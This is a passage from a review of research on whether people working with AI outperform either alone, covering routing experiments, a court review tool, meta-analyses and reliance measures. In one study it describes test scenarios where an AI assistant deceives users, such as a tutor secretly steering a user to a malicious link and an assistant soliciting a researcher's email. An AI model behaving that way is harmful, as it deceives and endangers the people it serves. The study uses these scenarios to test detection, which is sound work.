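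People tried to keep the images they found easy and hand the rest to the AI, which was a sensible rule. But they misjudged their own accuracy, so they kept images they went on to get wrong. Algorithm aversion didn't explain this, since people seemed to appreciate the AI's help.

For example, suppose a person would classify 60 of 100 images correctly and the AI 80. The person keeps the 50 images they feel surest about and gives the rest to the AI, which gets 40 of them right. If the person's confidence is a good guide to their accuracy, they might get 45 of their 50 right, for a total of 85. If their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy, they get 30 right, for a total of 70, which is 10 fewer than the AI would get alone.

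Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied when people let AI act alone. In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. On some questions, an AI teammate could answer without consulting anyone unless the team had muted it. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates than they would have without muting them. But only 9 per cent of muting decisions came at the best time, and 73 per cent came too late, when the AI might already have lost the team points.

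The tournaments also included the usual kind of advice, in which teams answered a question, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent for a randomly chosen AI. Their final answers were right 81.7 per cent of the time, above the 77.6 per cent they would have scored by always choosing the better of the two AI suggestions. The question writers had deliberately exploited the different weaknesses of people and AI, which made synergy easier to achieve. The AI systems' stated confidence was little help, and teams that used it to decide were right only 52.3 per cent of the time.

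### Routing questions by the AI's confidence

An AI system can delegate well only if its confidence is lower on the questions it gets wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). Their 1,886 questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving the user. The model answered each question 20 times and rated its confidence, and at least three online workers independently answered each question.

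The researchers set aside one group of questions that the AI almost always got right. They used 40 per cent of the rest to choose the confidence levels at which a question should go to people, and tested the resulting routing rules on the remaining 952. The AI alone scored 68.9 per cent, and the people's majority answer scored 49.9 per cent. The best routing rule scored 69.3 per cent, getting about four more questions right than the AI alone. The experiment was much too small to establish a gain of this size.

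People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so even a perfect rule for assigning each question to a person or the AI would have scored about 78 per cent. The actual rules achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain over the AI alone.

The AI's confidence was least useful on conversations that might involve deception, where it separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. These were also the conversations where people had the most to offer. In two of the three sets, they could correct the AI nearly as often as it could correct them. In one set, people noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant trying to get a researcher's email address, while the AI detected technical threats, such as suspicious links. Routing conversations by type of threat might therefore work better than routing them by confidence, but Xu and colleagues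 noticed this pattern afterwards and did not test such a rule.

### Showing two answers or assigning subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. Some people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For others, the AI split the question into about nine subtasks and answered each one. People had to answer the subtasks on which the AI was unsure, about a fifth of the total, and the AI then assembled a final answer. The results on the 122 test questions were:

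| | Right when the AI was right (%) | Right when the AI was wrong (%) | Right overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 43.5 | 19.3 | 28.4 |
| People shown the top two answers | 60.9 | 24.6 | 38.3 |
| People assigned subtasks | 35.8 | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| *AI alone* | *100* | *0* | *37.7* |

Seeing two answers produced a large augmentation gain but only a negligible lead over AI alone. That lead was a single question when majority answers were counted instead of individual ones. The augmentation gain was statistically significant only on questions that the AI got right.

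Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, 61 per cent of people adopted its suggestion, and they were right less often than those who rejected it. But people who saw the two answers did no worse on these questions than unaided people, so there is little sign that the suggestions made them give up right answers on average. A simpler explanation is that suggestions help most when they include the right answer.

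Assigning subtasks reduced accuracy slightly overall, but its effects varied greatly between types of question. By majority answer, the numbers of right answers were:

| Type of question | Questions | People unaided | AI alone | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts by searching | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Understanding long texts | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
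| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |

Fact-finding is the clearest case of people and AI dividing the work usefully. Many of the questions required several separate facts, and people could look up the ones the AI was unsure of. On long texts, the AI passed almost no subtasks to people, so their help can't have contributed much to the improvement over people working without AI.

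Deception detection failed completely because the AI split up the wrong problem. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to make the user click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten subtasks about gardening, none of which was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. On the science questions, the AI sometimes answered every subtask confidently but wrongly, so no subtasks were left for a person.

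### Finding evidence for court reviewers

A court can issue a *default judgment* against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests for these judgments in debt cases each year. Staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The audit found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10 per cent had another problem that should have reduced the amount owed.

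Worledge and colleagues worked with the court to build a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the tool searches the case file, which averages 55 pages, and extracts relevant quotations and tables. It discards any that it can't find in the original documents, then recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied. The AI does most of the searching, and a human reviewer, who can click through to the highlighted passage, decides every requirement.

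The researchers tested it with 66 law students, who each reviewed 12 cases with or without the tool. They took the right answers from the majority of three trained annotators. Accuracy on each requirement was:

| Requirement | Unaided (%) | AI alone (%) | With AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, within the time limit for suing | 78 | 87 | 88 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86 | 94 | 95 |
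| Debtor's address | 85 | 89 | 92 |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88 | 92 | 93 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Sworn declaration | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90 | 93 | 91 |

Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average than those without it and took about a quarter less time per requirement. Both differences were statistically significant. Students with the tool were also more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements. That lead averages about 1 point, and Worledge and colleagues do not show that it is significant, so the evidence for synergy is only suggestive. Students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but following the AI sometimes led them to make errors that unaided students avoided.

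Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. When students rejected a case over the written-off balance, they were right 57 per cent of the time with the tool and 30 per cent without it. But improvements that matter to debtors can also have little effect on accuracy. On the last requirement in the table, students with the tool caught 17 of the 18 mismatches between the amount requested and the complaint, while unaided students caught 11. Accuracy hardly improved because students with the tool also rejected more valid requests.

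The students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, which court staff don't normally have, so unaided staff might do worse than the unaided students. Staff are also more experienced and might rely on the tool differently after months of use. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court.

### Conditions for a gain

The AI outscored unaided people by only about 4 points on the court requirements, but by 19 points on the questions in Xu's routing experiment. A smaller lead usually makes synergy easier, as in Bansal's experiment, but it isn't essential. In the trivia tournaments the AI led by almost 17 points, and the teams still beat the AI systems because the two sides had different strengths and the players often recognised the right answer.

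People also did better when they could check the AI's work faster than they could do the task themselves, as in the maze experiments. A reviewer can confirm a payment date from a highlighted sentence much faster than by searching 55 pages. Xu and colleagues similarly found that suggestions helped when they pointed to something people could check in a long text, but tended to mislead people when checking was tedious.

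Both studies divided a larger question into parts, but lawyers and court staff had defined the parts in the court tool, whereas GPT-5-mini made up its own for each question. The court's checklist ensured that someone considered every legal requirement. Without such a list, the AI could leave out the main question, as it did with deception. (The next section covers the pooled association between division of labour and synergy.)

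Assigning whole cases requires a score that identifies which cases need a person. The mammography score appears to do this reasonably well, and a radiologist still reads the cases it rates as low risk, which limits the harm from a wrong score. Letting the AI decide those cases alone, as Agarwal and colleagues propose for some chest X-rays, would save more time but remove that protection.

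## What the pooled studies show

The results of the experiments described so far often conflict. For example, GPT-4 barely improved physicians' diagnoses, while teams of trivia players beat AI systems that had started well ahead of them. A *meta-analysis* puts the results of many experiments on a common scale and averages them. It can show which results are typical and which features of an experiment are associated with success.

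### The 2024 averages

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 met their conditions. To be included, a paper had to report how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how the two did together. The 74 papers contained 106 experiments, which produced 370 effect sizes because many tested several kinds of AI help or measured performance in several ways.

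| People with AI, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone (augmentation gain) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Whichever did better alone (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

On average, people working with AI did much better than people alone, but slightly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. No single study accounts for this shortfall, since the pooled effect stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when the researchers left out one effect size, experiment or paper at a time.

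Vaccaro and her co-authors originally called the first row "weak synergy". A referee, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, objected that a strong AI raising a weaker person's performance is no more synergy than using Google or Word is. Vaccaro's team renamed it "human augmentation".

The last two rows may seem to conflict, because people with AI did no worse than AI alone on average but did worse than the better of the two. A made-up example with two tasks shows how this can happen:

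| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 60 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Task B | 80 | 60 | 78 | 80 |
| *Average* | *70* | *70* | *76.5* | *80* |

Neither task shows synergy, yet across both tasks, working together does better than always using the person or always using the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues write that a person or an AI alone would have been better than the combinations they studied, but that is true only for someone who knows in advance which of the two is better at each task.

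### Who does better alone

The strongest predictor of synergy was whether the person or the AI did better alone:

| Better alone | Effect sizes | Augmentation gain (g) | Synergy (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Person | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

(The two figures in the second row measure the same thing, because the person is the baseline for both. They differ only because of how the statistical model handles the two groups together. Analysing the 121 effect sizes separately gives 0.39 for both.)

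Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the pattern can arise without it. In the 100-case example, the person scored 70, the AI scored 80 and they disagreed on 30 cases. Suppose the person accepts half of the right advice in those disagreements and a fifth of the wrong advice. Then suppose the person and the AI swap scores while the person's habits stay the same:

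| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Joint score | Compared with the person | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 70, AI 80 | 10 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 78 | +8 | −2 |
| Person 80, AI 70 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 20 | 81 | +1 | +1 |

The person tells right advice from wrong equally well in both rows, but only the second row shows synergy. This person usually keeps their own answer, which works well when they are better than the AI and badly when they are worse. The example also matches the pooled studies in showing a larger augmentation gain when the AI is stronger.

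People may also put in less effort when the AI is good. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

Many of the cases in earlier sections fit the pattern in the pooled studies. The physicians in Goh's study and the kidney doctors did much worse than the AI, and most of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than the risk score.

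The relative strength of the human and the AI helps predict the result, but some cases don't fit. The judge in Dane County made fewer mistakes than the risk score, by the researchers' measure, but did not improve by seeing it. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, which should have led to a large augmentation gain, but there was none. The trivia teams achieved synergy even though the AI was much stronger.

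### Hotel reviews and birds

To illustrate the effect of relative strength, Vaccaro and colleagues use the experiment on hotel reviews and bird images that the first section introduced. There was also a third task, labelling satellite images:

| Task | People alone (%) | AI alone (%) | Together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Classifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |
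| Labelling satellite images | about 90 | 73 | No significant change |

The satellite task fits the pooled pattern less well. People had their largest lead over the AI on this task, so the pattern would predict synergy, but the AI's help made no significant difference to their overall accuracy.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested whether it helps to tell people where an AI is weak. The researchers used a mock AI so that they could control its mistakes. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 items of two difficult kinds, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Some participants worked without AI, some saw its answers, and some saw its answers along with a note on each difficult item giving the AI's accuracy on that kind of item.

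Only the people who saw the notes did significantly better than people without AI, and the "together" figures of 69 and 90 per cent appear to come from that group. Each group had only about 25 people, and the improvement on birds was barely significant.

The notes had different effects on the two tasks. One difficult kind of bird image showed two similar woodpeckers. On these images, people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people without AI. The notes removed this harm, evidently because people could tell the woodpeckers apart once they had a reason to look.

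On hotel reviews, the notes did not significantly change accuracy on the difficult items. They helped mainly because people followed the AI more on the other reviews, where it was nearly always right. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know what to do after reading in a note that the AI was probably wrong.

Yet the notes were easy to use. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right on only 20 per cent of a certain kind of review, the opposite answer is right on 80 per cent. Someone who copied the AI on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the 10 difficult ones would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87 per cent, without reading any of them. People missed this chance for synergy, which required no skill at spotting fakes.

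The contrast between the tasks may therefore depend more on what people could do once they doubted the AI than on who was more accurate overall. They could identify the woodpeckers correctly by looking again, but rereading the reviews didn't help, and few people seem to have thought of reversing the AI's answer.

### Decision tasks and creation tasks

The type of task also predicted synergy. In *decision tasks*, people choose from a set of options or give a number. In *creation tasks*, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Average synergy was −0.27 for decision tasks and 0.19 for creation tasks, a statistically significant difference. But only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from creation tasks. The confidence interval for their average runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so it isn't clear that people and AI achieve synergy on these tasks.

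Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide naturally between a person and an AI. The person can supply the idea for an image and let the AI fill in routine details, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each make the whole decision.

The relative strength of people and AI might also explain much of the difference. On creation tasks, people with AI beat people alone by 0.52 and AI alone by 1.07, which suggests that the people were usually stronger than the AI. On decision tasks, the margins were 0.65 and 0.22, which suggests that the AI was usually stronger. The creation experiments all appeared by mid-2023, and AI systems have become much better at writing and drawing since, so if the synergy came from the AI's weakness, it may not last.

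For the same reason, we can't tell from the average of 0.19 whether the Boston Consulting Group consultants achieved synergy on the shoe project. They used GPT-4, which was probably better at writing than most of the AI systems behind that average.

The results for decision tasks also varied with the kind of answer:

| Answer | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 132 | −0.53 |
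| One of several categories | 180 | 0.11 |
| A number | 24 | −0.81 |

The last row is surprising because averaging the two estimates should make synergy easier. But the AI was usually much better than the people at these tasks, so they needed to weight its estimate heavily. If they underweighted it as much as Logg's participants did, the shortfall would be large.

### An update on generative AI

Few of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues released *AutoAnalysis*, a preprint that covers only generative AI and has almost no studies in common with the earlier one:

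| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation gain (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Effect sizes behind the gain | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind synergy | 370 | 171 |

The same pattern in a new set of studies is good evidence that it wasn't peculiar to older AI systems. But the estimate of synergy is much less certain than the size of the collection suggests. *AutoAnalysis* accepts papers that didn't measure the AI alone, so the synergy estimate relies on only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the gain. Excluding the eight outliers among the 54 changes the estimate from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still significantly below zero but means that the shortfall was not necessarily larger than in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that experiments that measure the AI alone may differ from those that don't.

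In the 2024 data, average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. The negative average for generative AI gives no sign that this rise continued, but the two sets of studies differ too much to show that it reversed.

AI agents did most of the work for *AutoAnalysis*. The researchers gave them 1,759 records from two databases and 12 earlier reviews. The agents then looked up every paper that cited or was cited by an included paper, and repeated this as they included more, which brought the total to 15,495 records. One OpenAI model read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another, GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted the numbers. The agents repeat the process on a schedule, so the published averages will change as new papers appear.

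The checks on this process were small. In what they call a sanity check, the researchers reviewed 30 papers at each of three stages: screening abstracts, deciding which papers to include and extracting numbers. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from another company, Anthropic, then checked its own random samples of 30. It agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the inclusion decisions, and the disagreements about inclusion arose when it couldn't get the full text. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

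The second model found no errors in its sample of 30 papers, but even if it missed none, almost one in ten of all the papers could still contain errors. Random errors would mostly add noise to the averages, but a systematic error would be more serious, for example if the AI often misread whether a low score meant good or bad performance. Vaccaro and colleagues say larger, independent audits are needed.

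### Dividing the work and explaining the advice

Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned parts of the work to people and AI in advance:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing patients' rehabilitation exercises (% right) | 75 | 87 | 93 |
| Classifying images (% right) | 67 | 75 | 84 |
| Summarising posts (quality out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

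In the first experiment, physical therapists gave feedback on particular features of a patient's performance, which the AI used to make the assessment. In the second, the AI kept the images on which its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's, and passed the rest to a person. In the third, people edited AI-drafted summaries and did worse than when they wrote their own. The average synergy was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so these experiments alone show very little.

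*AutoAnalysis* provides somewhat better evidence. Experiments in which people and AI divided the work had larger augmentation gains (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. When researchers test 20 features that make no difference, they can expect one to reach p = 0.05 by chance, so the synergy result is weak on its own. Researchers may also divide the work mainly in tasks that split easily. Dividing questions into subtasks had effects that ranged from useful on fact-finding to very harmful on deception, which suggests that the average conceals large differences between tasks.

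The pooled results on explanations differed between the two meta-analyses. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made practically no difference to synergy (−0.25 with them, −0.21 without), and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers spend less time on them. In *AutoAnalysis*, explanations were associated with larger augmentation gains (p = 0.002), but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such association with synergy.

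An explanation that merely persuades people to follow a stronger AI would produce this combination, as the heatmaps did on hotel reviews. Generative AI can also explain its answers better than older systems could, and the language model's explanations of LSAT questions helped people spot wrong answers. The pooled figures can't separate these two effects.

### Learning from outcomes

People can learn when to trust an AI if they find out which of its answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, checked whether the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people this chance. Only ten told participants the correct answer, known as *outcome feedback*, after each case or, in a few conditions, after every 30 cases. Participants typically did 30 cases in one session, with no practice.

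Their reanalysis, revised in August 2026, compared synergy with and without feedback:

| | Synergy without feedback (g) | Synergy with feedback (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Among studies with explanations, synergy was 0.60 higher in those that also had feedback. The 95 per cent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) for this difference runs from 0 to 0.94. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

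This would account for the disappointing average for explanations. People who never learn whether the AI was right can't find out which explanations come with wrong answers. With feedback, they might notice, for example, that the AI is wrong when it highlights only one or two words.

Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The positive figure also comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. The number of effect sizes involving explanations differs between the two papers, with 142 in the 2024 meta-analysis and 172 in the reanalysis.

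The biggest worry is that studies with feedback also differed from the others in other ways. According to the reanalysis, 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback came from Bansal's experiment, in which the AI was about as accurate as the people. This even match may therefore explain some of the apparent benefit of feedback. Berger and colleagues controlled for the features that Vaccaro and her co-authors had studied, one at a time, and the effects kept the same direction. However, those features show only whether the people or the AI performed better, not by how much.

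Three of the studies had published data on each case. In these, participants learned to follow a better AI more closely over time, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. This is more direct evidence of learning. However, following a better AI more often would only bring people closer to its accuracy, and to beat it they would also have to learn when it is wrong.

Even if feedback works, many workplaces, including courts, can't fully provide it. Feedback could be more useful in training, where an employer can use old cases with known answers.

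### How much the results vary

The results of individual experiments vary widely around these averages. Vaccaro and her co-authors estimate that 97.7 per cent of the variation in synergy in the 2024 data, and 93.8 per cent of the variation in augmentation gains, is due to something other than sampling error.

A more useful way to express this is to ask how far the true effect in a new experiment might be from the average. Taking the square root of the variances that Vaccaro and colleagues report, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.09 for synergy and 0.63 for augmentation gains. If they follow a bell curve, then:

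- synergy in a new experiment would usually fall between about −2.4 and 1.9, and would be positive about 42 per cent of the time
- the augmentation gain would usually fall between about −0.6 and 1.9, and would be positive about 84 per cent of the time

The individual results are consistent with the first estimate. In 140 of the 315 effect sizes for accuracy on decision tasks (44 per cent), people working with AI were more accurate than either alone, though some of those leads were probably due to chance. So synergy is not rare in these experiments, even though the average effect is negative.

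The features already discussed account for some of the variation, but much of it remains unexplained. Those features also tend to occur together, as creation tasks and weak AI do, and 106 experiments are too few to separate their effects.

### Results that researchers don't publish

If researchers publish successes more readily than failures, the average of published results will be too high. A common sign of this *publication bias* is that small published experiments show larger effects than big ones, because results vary more in small experiments and the impressive ones are more likely to be published.

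In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments tended to show larger augmentation gains. This may be because some studies with weaker results are missing, so the true gains are probably somewhat smaller than 0.64 and 0.53, though nobody knows by how much. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't correct the 2024 figure because many correction methods can overcorrect. For *AutoAnalysis*, they used a method that estimates how many studies are missing. It found none, but they say this doesn't resolve the concern. Small experiments can also show larger effects for other reasons, for instance if researchers supervise participants more closely.

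Publication bias is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Neither meta-analysis found significant signs of it for synergy. Any bias that does exist probably favours studies in which people and AI did better together, so the true average would be even lower than the published one.

### An average over chosen tasks

Researchers' choice of tasks is a bigger problem for interpreting the averages. According to Berger and colleagues, all 370 effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis came from laboratory or online experiments, not from people doing their ordinary work. The data therefore include nothing comparable to the judges, the Swedish screening programme or the software company in earlier sections.

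The mix of tasks also affects whether average synergy is positive or negative. The AI was stronger in about two thirds of the effect sizes. Using the pooled figures of −0.54 and 0.46, a rough calculation gives:

| Share of effect sizes where the AI is stronger | Average synergy (g) |
|---|---|
| Two thirds (as in the data) | −0.21 |
| Half | −0.04 |
| One third | 0.13 |

The average could therefore have been positive if the experiments had included more tasks that people do well, even if everyone had used the AI in the same way. A referee in the journal's *Peer Review Information* pointed out that researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well. This is reasonable, since there is little reason to offer people bad advice, but it makes the average a poor estimate for work in general. The referee also expected synergy to become rarer as AI improves.

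An employer who wants to know what to expect from AI should therefore first measure whether their staff or the AI does the job better alone. If the AI is better, the pooled results suggest that staff will improve with its help but probably won't match it. If the staff are better, the two together have a reasonable chance of doing better than either alone.

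## How to measure joint performance

When people working with AI do worse than expected, researchers usually say they rely on it too much or too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the same results can support both diagnoses. If a team scores below the AI alone, people seem to under-rely on the AI, because they would have done better by copying every recommendation. But when researchers sort the team's mistakes, they often find that most came from accepting wrong recommendations, which looks like over-reliance.

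This puzzle can arise in the 100-case example from the first section, where the person and the AI disagree on 30 cases. The AI is right in 20 of these and the person in 10. If the person accepts 15 of the 20 right recommendations and 9 of the 10 wrong ones, they score 76, which is 4 points below the AI alone. Accepting wrong advice accounts for 9 of their 14 mistakes in the disagreements. Yet rejecting more recommendations at random wouldn't help, because most of those they accept are right, and accepting every recommendation would raise their score only to 80. Their main problem is telling right recommendations from wrong ones, which neither "over-reliance" nor "under-reliance" describes.

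### Two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues therefore measure separately how often people follow the AI and how well they choose when to follow it. They measure how often with the reliance level, which counts only cases where the person and the AI disagree. Other studies count how often people's final answers match the AI's, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that this doesn't distinguish relying on the AI from simply agreeing with it. In the example, the person and the AI give the same answer from the start in 70 of the 100 cases, so someone who never followed the AI would still match it 70 per cent of the time.

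To measure how well people choose, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and picks one. This decision-maker knows how reliable each side is in each kind of case, but not which answer is right. They define four quantities:

- *rational baseline*: the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is better on average
- *rational benchmark*: the ideal decision-maker's score when choosing case by case
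- *reliance loss*: how far the ideal decision-maker's score would fall if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does
- *discrimination loss*: the rest of the gap between the benchmark and the real person's score, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases

They divide both losses by the possible gain, which is the benchmark minus the baseline.

Suppose that in the 100-case example, the only clue to who is right is how confident the person feels:

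| Person's confidence | Disagreements | Person right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Unsure | 18 | 2 | 16 |

The baseline is the AI's score of 80. The ideal decision-maker keeps the person's answer in the 12 cases where the person is confident and follows the AI in the other 18. This gets 24 of the 30 disagreements right, so the benchmark is 84. Perfect selection would score 90, but nobody could achieve that from confidence alone, because confident people are sometimes wrong.

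The person who follows the AI in 20 disagreements chosen at random scores 76.7. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 20 times would do so in all 18 unsure cases and 2 of the confident ones, and score 83.3. The reliance loss is therefore 84 − 83.3, or 0.7 points, and the discrimination loss is 83.3 − 76.7, or 6.7 points. Dividing each by the possible gain of 4 points gives 0.17 and 1.67. When the two add up to more than 1, as here, the person has done worse than the baseline.

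The same calculation for other people in the example gives:

| What the person does | Score | Best score at that reliance level | Reliance loss (points) | Discrimination loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 70 | 70 | 14 | 0 |
| Accepts 15 right and 9 wrong recommendations | 76 | 82 | 2 | 6 |
| Follows it in 20 cases, at random | 76.7 | 83.3 | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| Accepts 15 right and 5 wrong recommendations | 80 | 83.3 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
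| Always follows the AI | 80 | 80 | 4 | 0 |

The last two people both score 80 but need different help. The one who always follows the AI should keep their own answer when they feel confident. The other already follows the AI about as often as they should, but needs to get better at choosing when to do so.

Guo and colleagues say a person over-relies if they rely on the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, which in this example is 18 cases in 30. By that definition the random follower over-relies slightly, but if they cut back to 18 cases and still chose at random, their score would fall from 76.7 to 76. This is why Guo and colleagues measure the loss in points instead of the distance from the ideal level. If the person and the AI were both guessing, for example, every reliance level would give the same score, however far it was from the ideal.

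The two losses may also need different remedies. People who misjudge the AI's overall accuracy may only need to be told what it is. People who know its accuracy but follow it in the wrong cases may need better explanations or a reason to think harder. Guo and colleagues concede that in practice a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to the LSAT questions in Bansal's experiment, where people with AI outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve results further. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people in every condition followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this caused very little loss. They achieved only a small part of the possible gain, and most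 of the shortfall was discrimination loss. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss.

Making these participants warier of the AI would therefore have helped little. Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that show where the AI tends to be right or wrong, rather than how it reached its answer. Cabrera's notes on the AI's weak spots did roughly this, and they helped on bird images.

The exact size of the discrimination loss is less certain. Every test question is different, so researchers can't observe how often the AI is right on questions just like it. Guo and colleagues' main calculation treats each case as its own category, so the ideal decision-maker in effect knows the right answer and the benchmark is too high. In the 100-case example, this would raise the benchmark from 84 to 90, eliminate the random follower's reliance loss and double their discrimination loss to 13.3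 points. Guo and colleagues also tried grouping similar cases, which tends to set the benchmark too low, and report that their conclusions held.

The measures also require each person to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Bansal's participants saw the recommendation from the start, so any reanalysis has to estimate what each of them would have answered alone.

In Lai and Tan's hotel review experiment, the benchmark was barely above the baseline because the model was much more accurate than unaided people. People also followed the model too rarely. Even if they had chosen perfectly when to follow it, without following it more often, they would have scored below the model alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying synergy.

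Guo and colleagues also found that people who saw a statement of the model's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw the heatmap, and a similar reliance loss. This is surprising, because the statement was the same for every review. They suggest that people learned from the statement, but not from the heatmap, how the model's predictions related to the truth. It isn't obvious how that would help anyone choose between reviews.

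In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, online participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between people who saw the AI's prediction immediately and people who made their own prediction first. The reanalysis found that answering first brought people closer to the ideal reliance level but made them slightly worse at choosing which of the AI's predictions to follow. Similarly, people who had to think first in Buçinca's forcing designs accepted wrong advice less often but were hardly more accurate overall.

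This framework covers only a choice between two finished answers, so it doesn't fit numerical estimates or conversations with a chatbot.

### Whether participants could have known better

People can't choose well between their own answer and the AI's without knowing something about how reliable each is. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers shouldn't call a decision flawed unless the participant had enough information to find the best one. They call a decision problem *well-defined* if someone who perfectly understood what the researchers provided could work out the best response. Participants need to know their options, the possible outcomes and how the researchers will score each option under each outcome. They also need enough information to work out how likely each outcome is.

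In one of their examples, participants decide whether to book a flight that may be late. The payoffs are:

| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| **Book** | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| **Don't book** | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

If p is the probability of a delay, booking earns 0.5 − 1.5p on average and not booking earns −0.5 + 1.3p. Booking is therefore better only if p is below about 36 per cent. Someone who correctly puts the chance of a delay at 40 per cent should not book, even though the flight will probably be on time. Researchers who only checked whether the flight was late would mark this good decision as wrong six times out of ten. A participant who didn't know the payoffs could reasonably book.

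Knowing the AI's accuracy may not be enough either. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80 per cent of delayed flights and 80 per cent of punctual ones, and each wrong decision costs the same. If 10 flights in 100 are late, the AI predicts a delay for 8 of them and for 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of its 26 delay predictions (31 per cent) are then right, so participants should book even when it predicts a delay. If 50 flights in 100 are late, 80 per cent of its delay predictions are right, so participants should follow them. Participants who know only that the AI is 80 per cent accurate can't tell whether to follow a delay prediction.

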